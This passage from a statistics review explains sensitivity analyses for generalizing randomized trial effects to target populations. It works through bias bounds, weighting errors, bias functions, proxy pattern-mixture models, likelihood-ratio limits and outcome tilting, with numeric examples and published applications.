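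The straight-line assumption always holds for a trait that people either have or lack, because two points lie on a line. It can fail badly for a modifier with more than two values. Suppose a treatment adds 20 points for people with a medium level of some hormone and nothing for people with a low or high level. If everyone in the trial has a medium level, while half the target has a low level and half a high one, the average level is the same in both places, so the imbalance is zero even though the transported effect is 20 points too high.

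An analyst can get bounds by setting a limit $b$ on the strength and a limit $d$ on the imbalance, then reporting the transported effect plus or minus $b \times d$. With limits of 30 points and 0.3, the target effect in the running example is between 5 and 23 points. The real imbalance of 0.4 is over its limit, but the interval still contains the true value because the bias depends only on the product of strength and imbalance, which is within 9 points. For the same reason, the effect has many tipping points. It could reach zero with a strength of 20 points and an imbalance of 0.7, with 28 points and 0.5, or with 70 points and 0.2.

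### A modifier recorded only in the trial

Trials usually record more about people than surveys or medical registers do. If a modifier is missing only from the target data, the analyst can estimate its strength from the trial and has to guess only its average in the target. Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects*, developed a method for this case. Let $Z$ stand for the modifiers recorded in both places and $V$ for the one missing from the target. The target effect is

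$$\tau_{\text{target}} = \beta_a + \beta_z\,E[Z\mid S=0] + \beta_v\,E[V\mid S=0].$$

A regression on the trial data gives the three coefficients, and the target data give the average of $Z$. The analyst supplies a plausible range for the average of $V$.

Their example is a trial of group counselling and nicotine patches to help people in treatment for drug or alcohol dependence quit smoking. The outcome was the average number of cigarettes smoked per day over the eight weeks after a planned quit date. Among the 200 participants analysed, the counselling and patches reduced this average by about ten cigarettes. The target population was adults in the United States who had sought treatment for substance use and smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, represented by 934 people from a 2014 national survey.

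The treatment worked better for African-American participants and for heavier smokers, and worse for people with a high addiction score. The survey had no addiction score. In the trial the score averaged 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Nguyen and colleagues let the target's average vary from 3 to 5. At 3, the formula gives

$$-6.15 - 4.09\times 0.072 - 0.60\times 17.6 + 2.37\times 3 \approx -9.9,$$

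where 0.072 is the share of African-Americans in the target sample and 17.6 is the average number of cigarettes smoked there.

| Average addiction score in the target | Change in cigarettes per day | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9.87 | −12.51 to −7.23 |
| 5 | −5.13 | −7.98 to −2.28 |

Each extra point on the addiction score reduces the benefit by 2.37 cigarettes. If the model is right, the target population's average score would have to be above 7 to cancel the benefit, and the scale doesn't go that high.

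The model is the weaker part of the argument. Nguyen and colleagues chose the modifiers by a stepwise search through the covariates in a small trial, and the 95% interval for how strongly the addiction score modifies the effect was 0.33 to 4.41. When they first reweighted the participants to resemble the survey sample, the interval widened to between −1.77 and 5.30, so the data no longer clearly showed that the score is a modifier. With the reweighting, the estimated reduction ranged from 8.36 cigarettes down to 4.83, and the confidence interval for the lowest estimate came within one cigarette of zero.

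In the 2022 paper *Causal effect on a target population*, Bénédicte Colnet and co-authors showed that filling in the missing scores by linear imputation from the recorded covariates does not help. The analyst can learn how scores relate to age or race only from the trial, so the predictions are based on the trial's relationship even when applied to the target. If people in the target have higher scores than trial participants of the same age and race, the predictions will miss that difference.

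Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, extended the method to effects measured as ratios and to outcomes measured both before and after treatment. They recommend reweighting the trial before fitting the regression. The weights correct for some mistakes in how the regression handles the recorded covariates, but they also increase sampling error.

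Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an HIV drug combination. The outcome was the CD4 count, the number of CD4 immune cells in a fixed volume of blood. The trial data came from 933 simulated patients made to resemble those in a real trial, and the target population was people diagnosed with HIV in the United States in 2006. The target data did not show who had severe immune suppression, which 46% of the trial patients had, so they varied its assumed share in the target population from 20% to 60%.

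Without weights, the new treatment's advantage rose from 36.2 to 39.3 cells as the share increased. With weights, it fell from 38.4 to 37.5. The two analyses therefore reach opposite results on whether immune suppression makes the treatment work better or worse overall. Among white patients, adding the weights reduced the modifier's estimated strength from 25 cells to 5. The narrow range of 36 to 39 offers little reassurance because it mainly reflects a weak and poorly estimated modifier. Sampling error matters much more, with confidence limits of 26 and 51 cells.

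### A modifier recorded nowhere

The 2016 paper also proposed a method for modifiers that were not recorded even in the trial. It combined them into one variable, $U$, defined as whatever else changes the effect after accounting for the recorded modifiers, and let the analyst vary the strength of $U$ and its imbalance between trial and target. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew this method two years later. Leaving $U$ out of the regression can distort the estimated strength of the recorded modifiers, so the formula no longer works. Reweighting avoids that problem but requires the analyst to know the average of $U$ in the *reweighted* trial, which Nguyen and colleagues call an obscure quantity and unsuitable as a sensitivity parameter.

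The objection also applies to the identity above, since the imbalance left after adjustment is the difference between the reweighted trial and the target. The identity is correct, but the analyst may have no way to judge how large that imbalance is. In the age example, a geneticist might know that 70% of the participants and 30% of the target carry the trait, but couldn't tell from those figures that the remaining imbalance is zero. That would require knowing how common the trait is at each age in both the trial and the target.

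Asiaee and colleagues keep the two factors but express them as shares of variation, so that the analyst doesn't need to choose units for an unknown variable. Their bound is

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma_{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{R^2_{\tau}\,R^2_{S}}{\operatorname{Var}(S)\,(1-R^2_{S\sim X})}}.$$

Here $\sigma_\tau$ is the standard deviation of individual treatment effects among people with the same covariates. $R^2_\tau$ is the share of that variation that $U$ explains. $R^2_S$ is the share of the variation in trial membership that $U$ explains, beyond what the covariates explain, and $R^2_{S\sim X}$ is the share that the covariates explain. If a fraction $\pi$ of the people in the combined data are in the trial, $\operatorname{Var}(S)$ is $\pi(1-\pi)$.

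In the running example, suppose the trial and target samples are the same size and the treatment harms nobody. Half of all the people then have the trait, and a fifth of those benefit, so the treatment turns a failure into a success for 10% of people. The standard deviation of individual effects is 0.30. The trait explains 11.1% of the variation in effects and 16% of the variation in trial membership, and the bound is

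$$0.30\times\sqrt{\frac{0.111\times 0.16}{0.25}} = 0.08,$$

or 8 points, exactly the true bias.

Rearranging the formula shows how much $U$ must explain to cause a bias of size $B$:

$$R^2_{\tau}\,R^2_{S} \;\ge\; \operatorname{Var}(S)\,(1-R^2_{S\sim X})\left(\frac{B}{\sigma_\tau}\right)^2.$$

Asiaee and colleagues call the right-hand side the *robustness value*. When the question is whether bias could reverse the sign of the effect, $B$ is the transported effect itself. With a transported effect of 14 points, the robustness value is 0.054. The product for the trait is 0.018, a third of that, so the trait is too weak to reverse the sign. But the bias grows with the square root of the product, so the trait still removes 57% of the effect.

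The bound depends on the standard deviation of individual effects, $\sigma_\tau$, which no trial can measure. Success rates of 54% under treatment and 40% under control could mean that the treatment helped 14% of participants and harmed none, which gives a standard deviation of 35 points. They could also mean that it helped 54% and harmed 40%, which gives 96 points. The robustness value is about 0.041 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, a nearly eightfold difference from the same success rates.

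For an upper limit, Asiaee and colleagues suggest adding the variances of the outcomes in the two arms and taking the square root, which gives 70 points here. This limit holds only if people who would do well with the treatment don't tend to do badly without it, and this condition fails under the second reading. Huang uses a safer limit, which pairs the best treated outcomes with the worst untreated ones and gives the full 96 points.

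The shares of variation also depend on the relative sizes of the trial and target samples. When the samples are the same size, the trait explains 16% of the variation in trial membership. When the target sample is nine times as large as the trial, the same trait explains 6.4%. The $\operatorname{Var}(S)$ term in the formula offsets this change, so the bound stays correct, but a value of $R^2_S$ that seems reasonable in one study can be far too small or too large in another.

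The bound requires the straight-line model, and it also requires the strength and the imbalance to be the same at every value of the covariates. If the imbalance varies, an analyst can return to limits on strength and imbalance in their original units, provided the limits hold for every group. Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge that violations can make the bounds too narrow as well as too wide. In their abstract, they describe the bounds as conservative when the model is wrong, but coverage was below 95% in a simulation where the strength varied with a covariate.

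### Errors in the weights

Huang's 2022 preprint avoids the straight-line model by starting from the weights. Let $w$ be a participant's weight based on the recorded covariates, and $w^*$ the ideal weight that also takes $U$ into account, both scaled to average 1 in the trial. The error in the weight is $\varepsilon = w - w^*$. The reweighted trial estimates the average of $w\tau$, where $\tau$ is a participant's individual effect, but the target effect is the average of $w^*\tau$. The bias is therefore the average of $\varepsilon\tau$. Since $\varepsilon$ averages zero, this equals the covariance between the errors and the effects:

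$$\text{bias} = \rho\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}\;\sigma_\tau,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. In the running example, nobody recorded any covariates, so every participant has a weight of 1. The ideal weights are 0.43 for people with the trait and 2.33 for the others. Participants with the trait, who gain 20 points on average, therefore count 0.57 too much. The others count 1.33 too little but gain nothing. The bias is 0.7 × 0.57 × 20 = 8 points.

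Analysts don't know $\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)$, so Huang replaces it with something easier to interpret. For weights based on the probability of joining the trial, the variance of the ideal weights is the variance of the actual weights plus the variance of the errors. If $R^2$ is the share of the ideal weights' variance that comes from the errors, the bias is

$$\text{bias} = \rho\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}\;\sigma_\tau.$$

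Huang illustrates $R^2$ with a job-training programme in which motivation may affect both who takes part and how much they gain. If education and past earnings already capture most of the difference in motivation between the populations, adding motivation would hardly change the weights, so $R^2$ would be close to 0. It would be closer to 1 if they captured little of that difference.

The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship between $U$ and the outcome, and $U$ can stand for several variables at once. The hormone example, where the straight-line model failed, is still a problem, now because the trial had no participants with low or high hormone levels. Overlap therefore fails, and no weights could make the trial resemble the target.

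The analyst has to supply $R^2$, $\rho$ and $\sigma_\tau$. Huang stresses that all three have finite limits, unlike the parameters in many other methods. $R^2$ lies between 0 and 1. The correlation $\rho$ can't exceed $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ in size, where $c$ is the correlation between the actual weights and the individual effects, so if $c$ is 0.6, $\rho$ is between −0.8 and 0.8. But these limits don't usefully constrain the bias, because the variance of the errors grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches 1. It equals the variance of the weights when $R^2$ is 0.5, but is nine times that variance at 0.9 and 99 times at 0.99. If $R^2$ is exactly 1, as in the running example, the formula is undefined and the analyst has to guess the variance of the ideal weights directly.

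Asiaee and colleagues describe Huang's 2024 published version as a two-parameter analysis. In the preprint, Huang counts the spread of individual effects as a third parameter but already advises researchers to fix it at its upper limit and vary only $R^2$ and $\rho$. This is cautious, since a larger spread allows a larger bias. It can also make a sound result look fragile, because at the upper limit the treatment would harm nearly as many people as it helps.

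### Setting the size of the difference directly

Researchers often suspect that trial participants are unusual without being able to say how. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, argue that this is the typical situation, with many unknown or unrecorded variables at work, and that a method built around one named modifier is then of little use. They skip the modifier and describe the departure itself. For each treatment $a$, the *bias function* is the gap in average outcomes between trial and target among people with the same covariates:

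$$u_a(X) = E[Y(a)\mid X,S=1] - E[Y(a)\mid X,S=0].$$

Rearranging this definition and averaging over the target's covariates gives

$$E[Y(a)\mid S=0] = E\big[E[Y\mid X,S=1,A=a]\;\big|\;S=0\big] - E[u_a(X)\mid S=0].$$

The first term on the right is the usual transported average, and the second is a correction that the analyst chooses. If we do this for both treatments and subtract, we find that the bias in the effect is the average of $u_1 - u_0$. In the running example, $u_1$ is 54 − 46 = 8 points and $u_0$ is 0.

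A simple version uses one constant for each treatment and tries many pairs. In the running example, the target effect in percentage points would be:

| | $u_0=-8$ | $u_0=0$ | $u_0=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1=-8$ | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| $u_1=0$ | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| $u_1=8$ | −2 | 6 | 14 |

The effect stays at 14 points whenever the two numbers are equal, because a gap that is the same with and without the treatment cancels out. In the worst case, participants do unusually well with the treatment and unusually badly without it.

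The bias functions describe only the gap, so they cover departures with any cause, including a treatment that clinics deliver differently from the trial's protocol. If the bias functions are correct, the corrected doubly robust estimator still works when either of its two models is correct. Huang objects that specifying the functions correctly may be difficult. But for the average effect in the whole target, only each function's average over the target's covariates matters, so a constant is enough as long as the analyst's range includes that average. Letting the functions vary with age or sex matters more when an analyst wants effects for subgroups, or knows more about some groups than others.

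Choosing the range is harder, because the method sets no limit on it and neither the trial data nor the target covariates show whether $u_1 - u_0$ is more likely to be 2 points or 20. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues illustrate the method with a hepatitis C trial. They had outcomes from ten research centres and based the range on how much average outcomes differed between centres. An analyst with a single-centre trial can't make that comparison.

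### Using recorded differences as a guide

Andridge, Song and West (2025), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model*, tie the size of the hidden difference to the recorded differences. In each arm of the trial, they fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the recorded covariates, and they call the prediction a *proxy* for the outcome. They then compute the average proxy in the target, which requires only summary statistics of its covariates, not data on individuals.

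The analyst chooses a sensitivity parameter $\phi_a$ between 0 and 1 for each arm. At 0, taking part in the trial depends on the proxy but not on the outcome itself, which is the usual transport assumption. At 1, it depends on the outcome that the person would have under treatment $a$, and not on the proxy. The estimated average outcome in the target is

$$\hat\mu_a = \bar y_a + \frac{\phi_a+(1-\phi_a)\rho_a}{\phi_a\rho_a+(1-\phi_a)}\cdot\frac{s_{y,a}}{s_{x,a}}\,\big(\bar x_{a,\text{target}}-\bar x_{a,\text{trial}}\big).$$

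Here $\bar y_a$ is the average outcome in that arm of the trial, $\bar x$ is the average proxy, $s_y$ and $s_x$ are the standard deviations of the outcome and the proxy, and $\rho_a$ is the correlation between them in the trial. The first fraction equals $\rho_a$ when $\phi_a$ is 0 and rises to $1/\rho_a$ when $\phi_a$ is 1. If the correlation is 0.4 and the target's average proxy is a tenth of a standard deviation below the trial's, the estimated average outcome falls by 0.04 standard deviations under the transport assumption, by 0.1 when $\phi_a$ is 0.5, and by 0.25 when $\phi_a$ is 1. If people joined the trial because of the outcome itself, a small difference in a weak predictor indicates a much larger difference in the outcome.

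Andridge and colleagues applied this to a trial that randomly assigned 200 women who had survived breast cancer to twelve weeks of Hatha yoga or a waiting list. Three months later, the yoga group had less fatigue and more vitality. The target was the 1,437 eligible women at the same site who had not taken part. Their medical records included age, race, cancer stage and type of treatment, but these predicted the outcomes only weakly, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.39.

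If participation depends on how women would feel without yoga, the estimated benefit shrinks as $\phi_0$ increases, reaching zero at about 0.9 for fatigue and 0.8 for vitality. If it depends on how they would feel with yoga, the estimated benefit grows. If it depends equally on both, the corrections to the two arms largely cancel and the estimated effect hardly changes.

Andridge and colleagues conclude that the direction of both effects is robust, because only a very strong dependence on the untreated outcome would remove them. At the tipping points, the formula's correction to the untreated average is nearly six times as large as under the transport assumption. A correction that large may still be realistic, because the usual one uses only age, race, cancer stage and type of treatment. A woman's existing fatigue could plausibly affect both her decision to join a yoga trial and her later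 fatigue much more than these do. The robustness also applies only to the point estimates, since the 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, include zero for values of $\phi_0$ very close to 0.

Andridge and colleagues suggest judging whether such selection is likely by asking a small sample of non-participants about the main outcomes and comparing them with the trial's control group. If that isn't possible, researchers can compare the women who signed up early with those who hesitated, on the theory that late volunteers resemble people who never volunteer. Andridge and colleagues also recommend checking whether the averages implied by each value of $\phi_a$ are scientifically plausible. In the yoga trial, the averages stayed within the limits of both scales even at the tipping points.

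The method assumes that outcomes and proxies follow a normal distribution, so this version isn't suitable for success rates. It also takes the direction of the hidden difference from the recorded covariates. Within each arm, every value of $\phi_a$ moves the average in the same direction as the usual correction, but further. If participants are healthier than the target on the recorded covariates but less healthy in some unrecorded way, the correction can move that arm's average in the wrong direction.

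If the average proxies are the same in the trial and the target, there is no difference to enlarge, so the estimate is the same for every value of $\phi_a$. This happens when participation depends only on an unrecorded variable that is unrelated to the recorded covariates, as with the trait in the running example. The resulting interval has zero width, which readers could mistake for a very robust result. Andridge and colleagues recommend using bias functions or Huang's method in that situation, since neither needs a recorded difference.

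## How wide are the bounds if outcomes may shift only so far?

A bias function limits the gap between average outcomes in the trial and the target. One can instead limit how far the whole distribution of outcomes may differ, whatever the cause. Asiaee and colleagues (2026) do this with a single number, Λ. For each value of Λ, they derive the narrowest interval for the target effect that the trial data justify.

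### One limit for every outcome

Take people with the same covariates $x$ and the same treatment $a$, and compare how probable each outcome $y$ is in the target and in the trial:

$$r_a(x,y) = \frac{f_{\text{target}}(y\mid a,x)}{f_{\text{trial}}(y\mid a,x)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda} \le r_a(x,y) \le \Lambda.$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the outcome, or its probability density if the outcome is continuous. The ratio $r_a$ is a likelihood ratio, and Λ is the *likelihood-ratio limit*. When Λ is 1, the two distributions are identical and the transport assumption holds. When Λ is 2, every outcome is between half and twice as probable in the target as in the trial. The target's probabilities must add up to 1 at each value of the covariates, so some outcomes can be more probable in the target than in the trial only if others are less probable.

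When $\Lambda$ limits the ratio, the average outcome among people with the same covariates and treatment can shift by at most $\Lambda-1$ times the trial's average absolute outcome. But a limit on the shift in the average doesn't limit the ratio. For example, if everyone in the trial scores 5, while half the target scores 0 and half scores 10, the averages match but the distributions don't overlap.

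### Finding the worst case by sorting

The highest average outcome that Λ permits in the target comes from moving as much probability as possible from low outcomes to high ones. If a low outcome had more than its minimum probability while a higher outcome had less than its maximum, moving a little probability from the low outcome to the higher one would raise the average and keep the total at 1. So when the average is highest, every outcome above some switch point has a ratio of Λ, and every outcome below it has a ratio of 1/Λ. Only an outcome exactly at the switch point can have a ratio in between.

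The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes the switch point. If $h$ is the share of trial outcomes above it, then

$$\Lambda h + \frac{1-h}{\Lambda} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{1}{\Lambda+1}.$$

With Λ = 2, the target's average outcome is highest when the top third of the trial's outcomes make up two thirds of the target's, and lowest when the bottom third do.

In a sample, Asiaee and colleagues first weight the participants in one arm to match the target's covariates, then sort them by outcome. Each participant starts with the minimum, which is the original weight divided by Λ. This uses up 1/Λ of the total weight. The algorithm hands out the rest from the top, raising each participant to Λ times the original weight before moving on to the next, until nothing is left. Here is the calculation for five participants with equal weights and Λ = 2:

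| Score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Minimum weight | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | |
| Highest average | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 5.6 |
| Lowest average | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.4 |

The minimum weights add up to 50%. The participant with the top score can receive another 30% of the weight, which leaves 20% for the participant with the next-highest score. The analyst repeats the calculation in the other arm. The lowest target effect is the lowest treated average minus the highest untreated average, and the highest target effect is the highest treated average minus the lowest untreated average.

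### Success rates

For a success rate $p$, no sorting is necessary, because there are only two outcomes. The success rate in the target can't be more than Λ times the trial's, so it is at most $\Lambda p$. The failure rate can't be less than $(1-p)/\Lambda$, so the success rate is also at most $1-(1-p)/\Lambda$. Both conditions apply, and the smaller number is the upper bound. The same reasoning from the other side gives the lower bound:

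$$\max\left\{\frac{p}{\Lambda},\; 1-\Lambda(1-p)\right\} \;\le\; p_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \min\left\{\Lambda p,\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\Lambda}\right\}.$$

For the running example, the formulas give these bounds:

| Λ | Treated success in target | Untreated success in target | Target effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 40% | +14 |
| 1.10 | 49.4% to 58.2% | 36.4% to 44.0% | +5.4 to +21.8 |
| 1.17 | 46.0% to 60.8% | 34.1% to 47.0% | −1.0 to +26.7 |
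| 1.50 | 36.0% to 69.3% | 26.7% to 60.0% | −24.0 to +42.7 |
| 2 | 27.0% to 77.0% | 20.0% to 70.0% | −43.0 to +57.0 |

The sign of the effect becomes uncertain once the lowest treated rate equals the highest untreated rate. This happens when $1-0.46\Lambda = 0.40\Lambda$, or at a Λ of about 1.16. A 16% change in the probability of each outcome is therefore enough to make a 14-point benefit uncertain.

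The hidden trait causes a slightly larger shift than that. It lowers the treated success rate from 54% in the trial to 46% in the target, so the failure rate rises from 46% to 54%, a ratio of about 1.17. An analyst who knew the right limit would report bounds of −1.0 to +26.7 points. The true effect is +6 points, but the analyst couldn't tell from these bounds whether the treatment helps.

With Λ = 2, the interval is 100 points wide. That is as wide as the worst-case bounds for someone who knows the target's untreated success rate but assumes nothing about the treated rate.

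A given Λ has less effect on outcomes that are rare in both arms. Suppose the trial's success rates were 24% and 10%, again a 14-point effect. The untreated rate could rise and the treated rate could fall by at most a factor of Λ each, so they would meet when $\Lambda^2 = 24/10$, at a Λ of about 1.55. Tipping points from trials with different success rates therefore aren't directly comparable, even if the effects are the same size.

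### Why the bounds have slack

The lower bound of −1.0 combines the correct treated rate, 46%, with an untreated rate of 47%, although the true untreated rate is still 40%. The model limits each arm separately, so the worst case has treated people doing worse than in the trial while untreated people do better. A hidden trait can shift the arms in opposite directions like this, but many departures shift both in the same direction or shift only one.

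A survey of untreated people in the target would make these bounds much narrower. With the untreated rate fixed at 40%, a Λ of 1.17 gives an effect between 6.0 and 20.8 points, and the tipping point rises from 1.16 to 1.35.

Because the worst case uses both arms, the interval can include the true effect even when Λ is too small to allow the true shift. In the running example, the interval includes the true effect of 6 points once Λ reaches about 1.09, although the true shift requires 1.17. In simulations by Asiaee and colleagues, the intervals also nearly always contained the true effect at values of Λ well below the largest likelihood ratio, but the model does not guarantee this below that ratio.

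Continuous outcomes also widen the bounds more than necessary because the limit has to hold even for extreme outcomes, which barely affect the average. Suppose outcomes follow the same bell curve in both places, except that the target's is shifted up by 0.2 standard deviations. Three standard deviations below the trial's average, outcomes are then about 1.9 times as common in the trial as in the target. A Λ of 1.9 would cover this shift within three standard deviations of the trial's average, but it would also allow the average to move by about 0.5 standard deviations. The ratio keeps growing further out, so if outcomes are unbounded, no finite Λ covers even a tiny shift of this kind.

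Asiaee and colleagues assume that outcomes have a highest and a lowest possible value, warning that the worst-case average could otherwise be infinite. But by their own inequality, this average is finite whenever the trial's average absolute outcome is finite. The bigger difficulty with unbounded outcomes is that the true shift may exceed every Λ.

The model still narrows the worst-case bounds considerably. In a simulation with continuous outcomes and a true effect of 2.25, the worst-case bounds were 14.6 wide, while the bounds with Λ = 2 had an average width of 2.8. For success rates, the average width with Λ = 2 was 0.98, which Asiaee and colleagues describe as the tightest of the outcome types they tested. That comparison is misleading because an effect on a success rate can only range from −1 to 1, and an interval 98 percentage points wide is rarely narrow enough to support a conclusion.

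### The same limit in Tan's model for confounding

The idea of limiting a ratio comes from studies without randomization. Tan, in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores* (2006), examined how far estimates could change if a hidden variable had influenced who got the treatment. In his *marginal sensitivity model*, as stated by Dorn and Guo in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021), learning the hidden variable $U$ can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ among people with the same covariates. If half of these people get the treatment and Λ is 2, an individual's true chance of getting it is between one third and two thirds.

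The model carries over to transport if membership of the trial takes the place of treatment. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\text{odds}(S=1\mid X,U)}{\text{odds}(S=1\mid X)} = \frac{\Pr(U\mid X,S=1)}{\Pr(U\mid X,S=0)}.$$

Limiting how much $U$ changes the odds of being in the trial therefore also limits how much the distribution of $U$ can differ between the trial and the target. Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021) set this limit, Γ (gamma), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, and cite Tan's model as the closest to theirs. According to Dorn and Guo, Tan's original version used the potential outcomes as the hidden variable. Replacing $U$ with the potential outcome $Y(a)$ gives the likelihood ratio that Asiaee and colleagues limit.

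Although Γ and Λ have the same form, reasonable values for them can be far apart. In the running example, people without the trait make up 30% of the trial and 70% of the target, so Γ has to be at least 2.33. The outcome distributions of treated people in the trial and the target differ by a factor of only 1.17, because many people with the trait fail and many without it succeed. The ratio for outcomes can never exceed the ratio for the modifier, since the outcome distribution averages over people with and without the trait.

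An analyst who sets Γ = 2.33 and knows nothing else about the trait has to allow the success rates to change by that factor, which gives a target effect between −51 and +63 points. The bounds are much wider than they would be with information about how strongly the trait affects success, which a limit on the trait alone does not provide. It may still be easier to discuss how common a trait is than how much the outcomes differ.

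### Narrowing the bounds with covariates

To compute their bounds, Nie and colleagues start with the usual weights, which make the trial resemble the target on recorded covariates. They multiply each participant's weight by an unknown number between 1/Γ and Γ, then use linear programming to find the multipliers that give the highest and lowest effects.

In the basic version, the multipliers can change the total weight, so with Γ = 2.33 the treated success rate of 54% could become 126%. Nie and colleagues therefore also require that the treated and control groups each still match the target's covariate averages after reweighting.

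Suppose 90% of young people and 10% of old people succeed with the treatment, and the target is half young and half old, so the average success rate is 50%. If the limit is 1.5 and only the total weight has to stay fixed, the target's success rate could be anywhere from 33.3% to 66.7%. But the upper end gives extra weight to successes, who are mostly young, and so implies that the target is 63% young when it is known to be 50% young. Requiring the age shares to match narrows the range to between 45.8% and 54.2%, a quarter of the width. This requirement narrows the range most when the covariates predict the outcome well, and not at all when they are unrelated to it.

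Nie and colleagues tried the method on California's GAIN programme, which helped people on welfare find work. Several counties had run their own randomized trials, so the researchers could use the Los Angeles trial to predict the effect on average quarterly income in Riverside and compare the prediction with Riverside's trial. They also used Riverside's trial to predict the effect in Los Angeles. Matching the covariates clearly narrowed the bounds in both directions, and the intervals reached the measured effect as Γ increased. This is weak evidence for the method, because bounds that keep widening will reach almost any value. It matters more whether someone would have chosen a large enough Γ in advance.

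The method assumes overlap on the hidden characteristics as well as the recorded ones, and a correct model for the covariate weights. If the model may be wrong by up to a factor $M$, Nie and colleagues suggest multiplying Γ by $M$, which widens the bounds further.

The weights must reproduce more than a few covariate averages. They must also match the share of young women, the share of smokers over 60, and every other feature of the covariate distribution. Dorn and Guo proved that, for Tan's model, balancing a single quantity gives the same bounds as imposing all these requirements. That quantity is the outcome that separates the top $1/(\Lambda+1)$ of people from the rest at each value of the covariates, which is the switch point in the sorting argument. Poor estimates of the switch points make the bounds too wide rather than too narrow, at least in large samples.

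In one example, a coin flip assigns treatment and outcomes depend on a covariate. With Λ = 2, the average treated outcome must be within 0.27 of zero. Under an older method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, which ignores these requirements, the margin is at least 0.86 when the covariate's standard deviation is 3, and it grows without limit as the standard deviation increases.

The same problem affects the sorting algorithm of Asiaee and colleagues. Their definition requires probabilities to add up to 1 at every value of the covariates, but the algorithm sorts everyone in an arm together and keeps only the total fixed. In the age example, it would give the wide range of 33.3% to 66.7%. Its results are sharp only if the covariates don't help predict the outcome.

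Asiaee and colleagues report that their intervals had about 98% of the width of the ideal ones. But they computed the ideal width by running the same algorithm on a simulated trial of 100,000 people, so this check could not show whether the algorithm itself makes intervals too wide. In their simulation with continuous outcomes, the stated design implies a sharp interval about 2.44 wide when Λ is 2, while the algorithm's interval on the large sample was 2.82 wide. The error is conservative, but it makes a result look more fragile than it is. With a few groups, such as age bands, running the algorithm within each group and averaging the results over the target population corrects it.

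### Tilting the outcome distribution

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, replace the worst case with a smooth change. They assume that the target's outcome distribution is a *tilted* version of the trial's:

$$f_{\text{target}}(y\mid a,x) \;\propto\; e^{\eta_a q(y)}\, f_{\text{trial}}(y\mid a,x).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that probabilities add up to 1. The analyst chooses an increasing function $q$, often the outcome itself, and one number $\eta_a$ for each arm. The transport assumption holds when $\eta_a = 0$. A positive value makes high outcomes more common in the target, and a negative value makes them rarer.

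For a success rate, tilting multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\eta_a}$:

$$p_{\text{target}} = \frac{e^{\eta_a}p}{e^{\eta_a}p + (1-p)}.$$

The tilting method always keeps a success rate between 0% and 100%. A bias function can push it outside that range, for example by subtracting 50 points from a success rate of 40% to give -10%. Dahabreh and colleagues developed the tilting method partly for this reason, as their earlier bias functions work best for outcomes without natural limits.

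In the running example, $\eta_1 = -0.32$ lowers the treated rate from 54% to 46%. With $\eta_0 = 0$, the target effect is then 6 points. As with bias functions, each pair of values gives a single effect, so the analyst tries a range of pairs.

The parameter also describes who joins the trial. Among people with the same covariates, those who would succeed under treatment $a$ have $e^{\eta_a}$ times the odds of being outside the trial that those who would fail have. In the example, this factor is about 0.73, so people who would succeed with the treatment are less likely to be outside the trial.

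An analyst could model these odds directly, but would then have to estimate one participation model from the treated group and another from the control group. The two models can imply different chances of joining the trial for the same person. Starting from the outcome distributions avoids this contradiction, but the resulting estimator isn't doubly robust.

Dahabreh and colleagues applied the method to the 1,688 eligible heart patients in the Coronary Artery Surgery Study who had complete covariate data. Of these, 733 had agreed to randomization and 955 had declined. The outcome was death within ten years, and the covariates included age, the severity of chest pain and how well the heart pumped.

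To keep the analysis to one number, they set $\eta_1 = -\eta_0 = \eta$ and varied $\eta$ from 0 to 1. As $\eta$ increases, the risk of death among patients who declined rises with surgery and falls with drugs alone, relative to similar participants. This would happen if the trial attracted the patients who stood to gain most from surgery. Setting $\eta = 1$ is a strong departure, since a 20% risk in both arms of the trial would become about 40% with surgery and 8% with drugs alone.

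The results were more sensitive for the patients who had declined than for all eligible patients, because the full group includes participants whose outcomes the researchers observed. When the researchers replaced the standard outcome regression with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, the doubly robust estimator became somewhat less sensitive. The difference was largest at extreme values of $\eta$. The choice of outcome model therefore affected the sensitivity analysis, although it had hardly mattered under the transport assumption.

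The benefit of surgery was small, so a small shift in outcomes would cancel it. Suppose the transported ten-year risks were 18% with surgery and 20% without. An $\eta$ of about 0.07, near the bottom of its range from 0 to 1, would make them equal.

For success rates, tilting can produce any change that a limit on likelihood ratios permits, but the analyst measures the change by a factor for the odds instead of a factor for the probabilities. The two approaches differ more for continuous outcomes. Tilting a bell curve with $q(y)=y$ moves it sideways without changing its spread, and no finite Λ covers that shift. But this tilt can't represent a target where both very good and very bad outcomes are more common, whereas the likelihood-ratio model can. Tilting is more convincing when the analyst has a reason to expect such a smooth change, and a limit Λ is more convincing when the shape of the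 change is unknown.

### Medians and other quantiles

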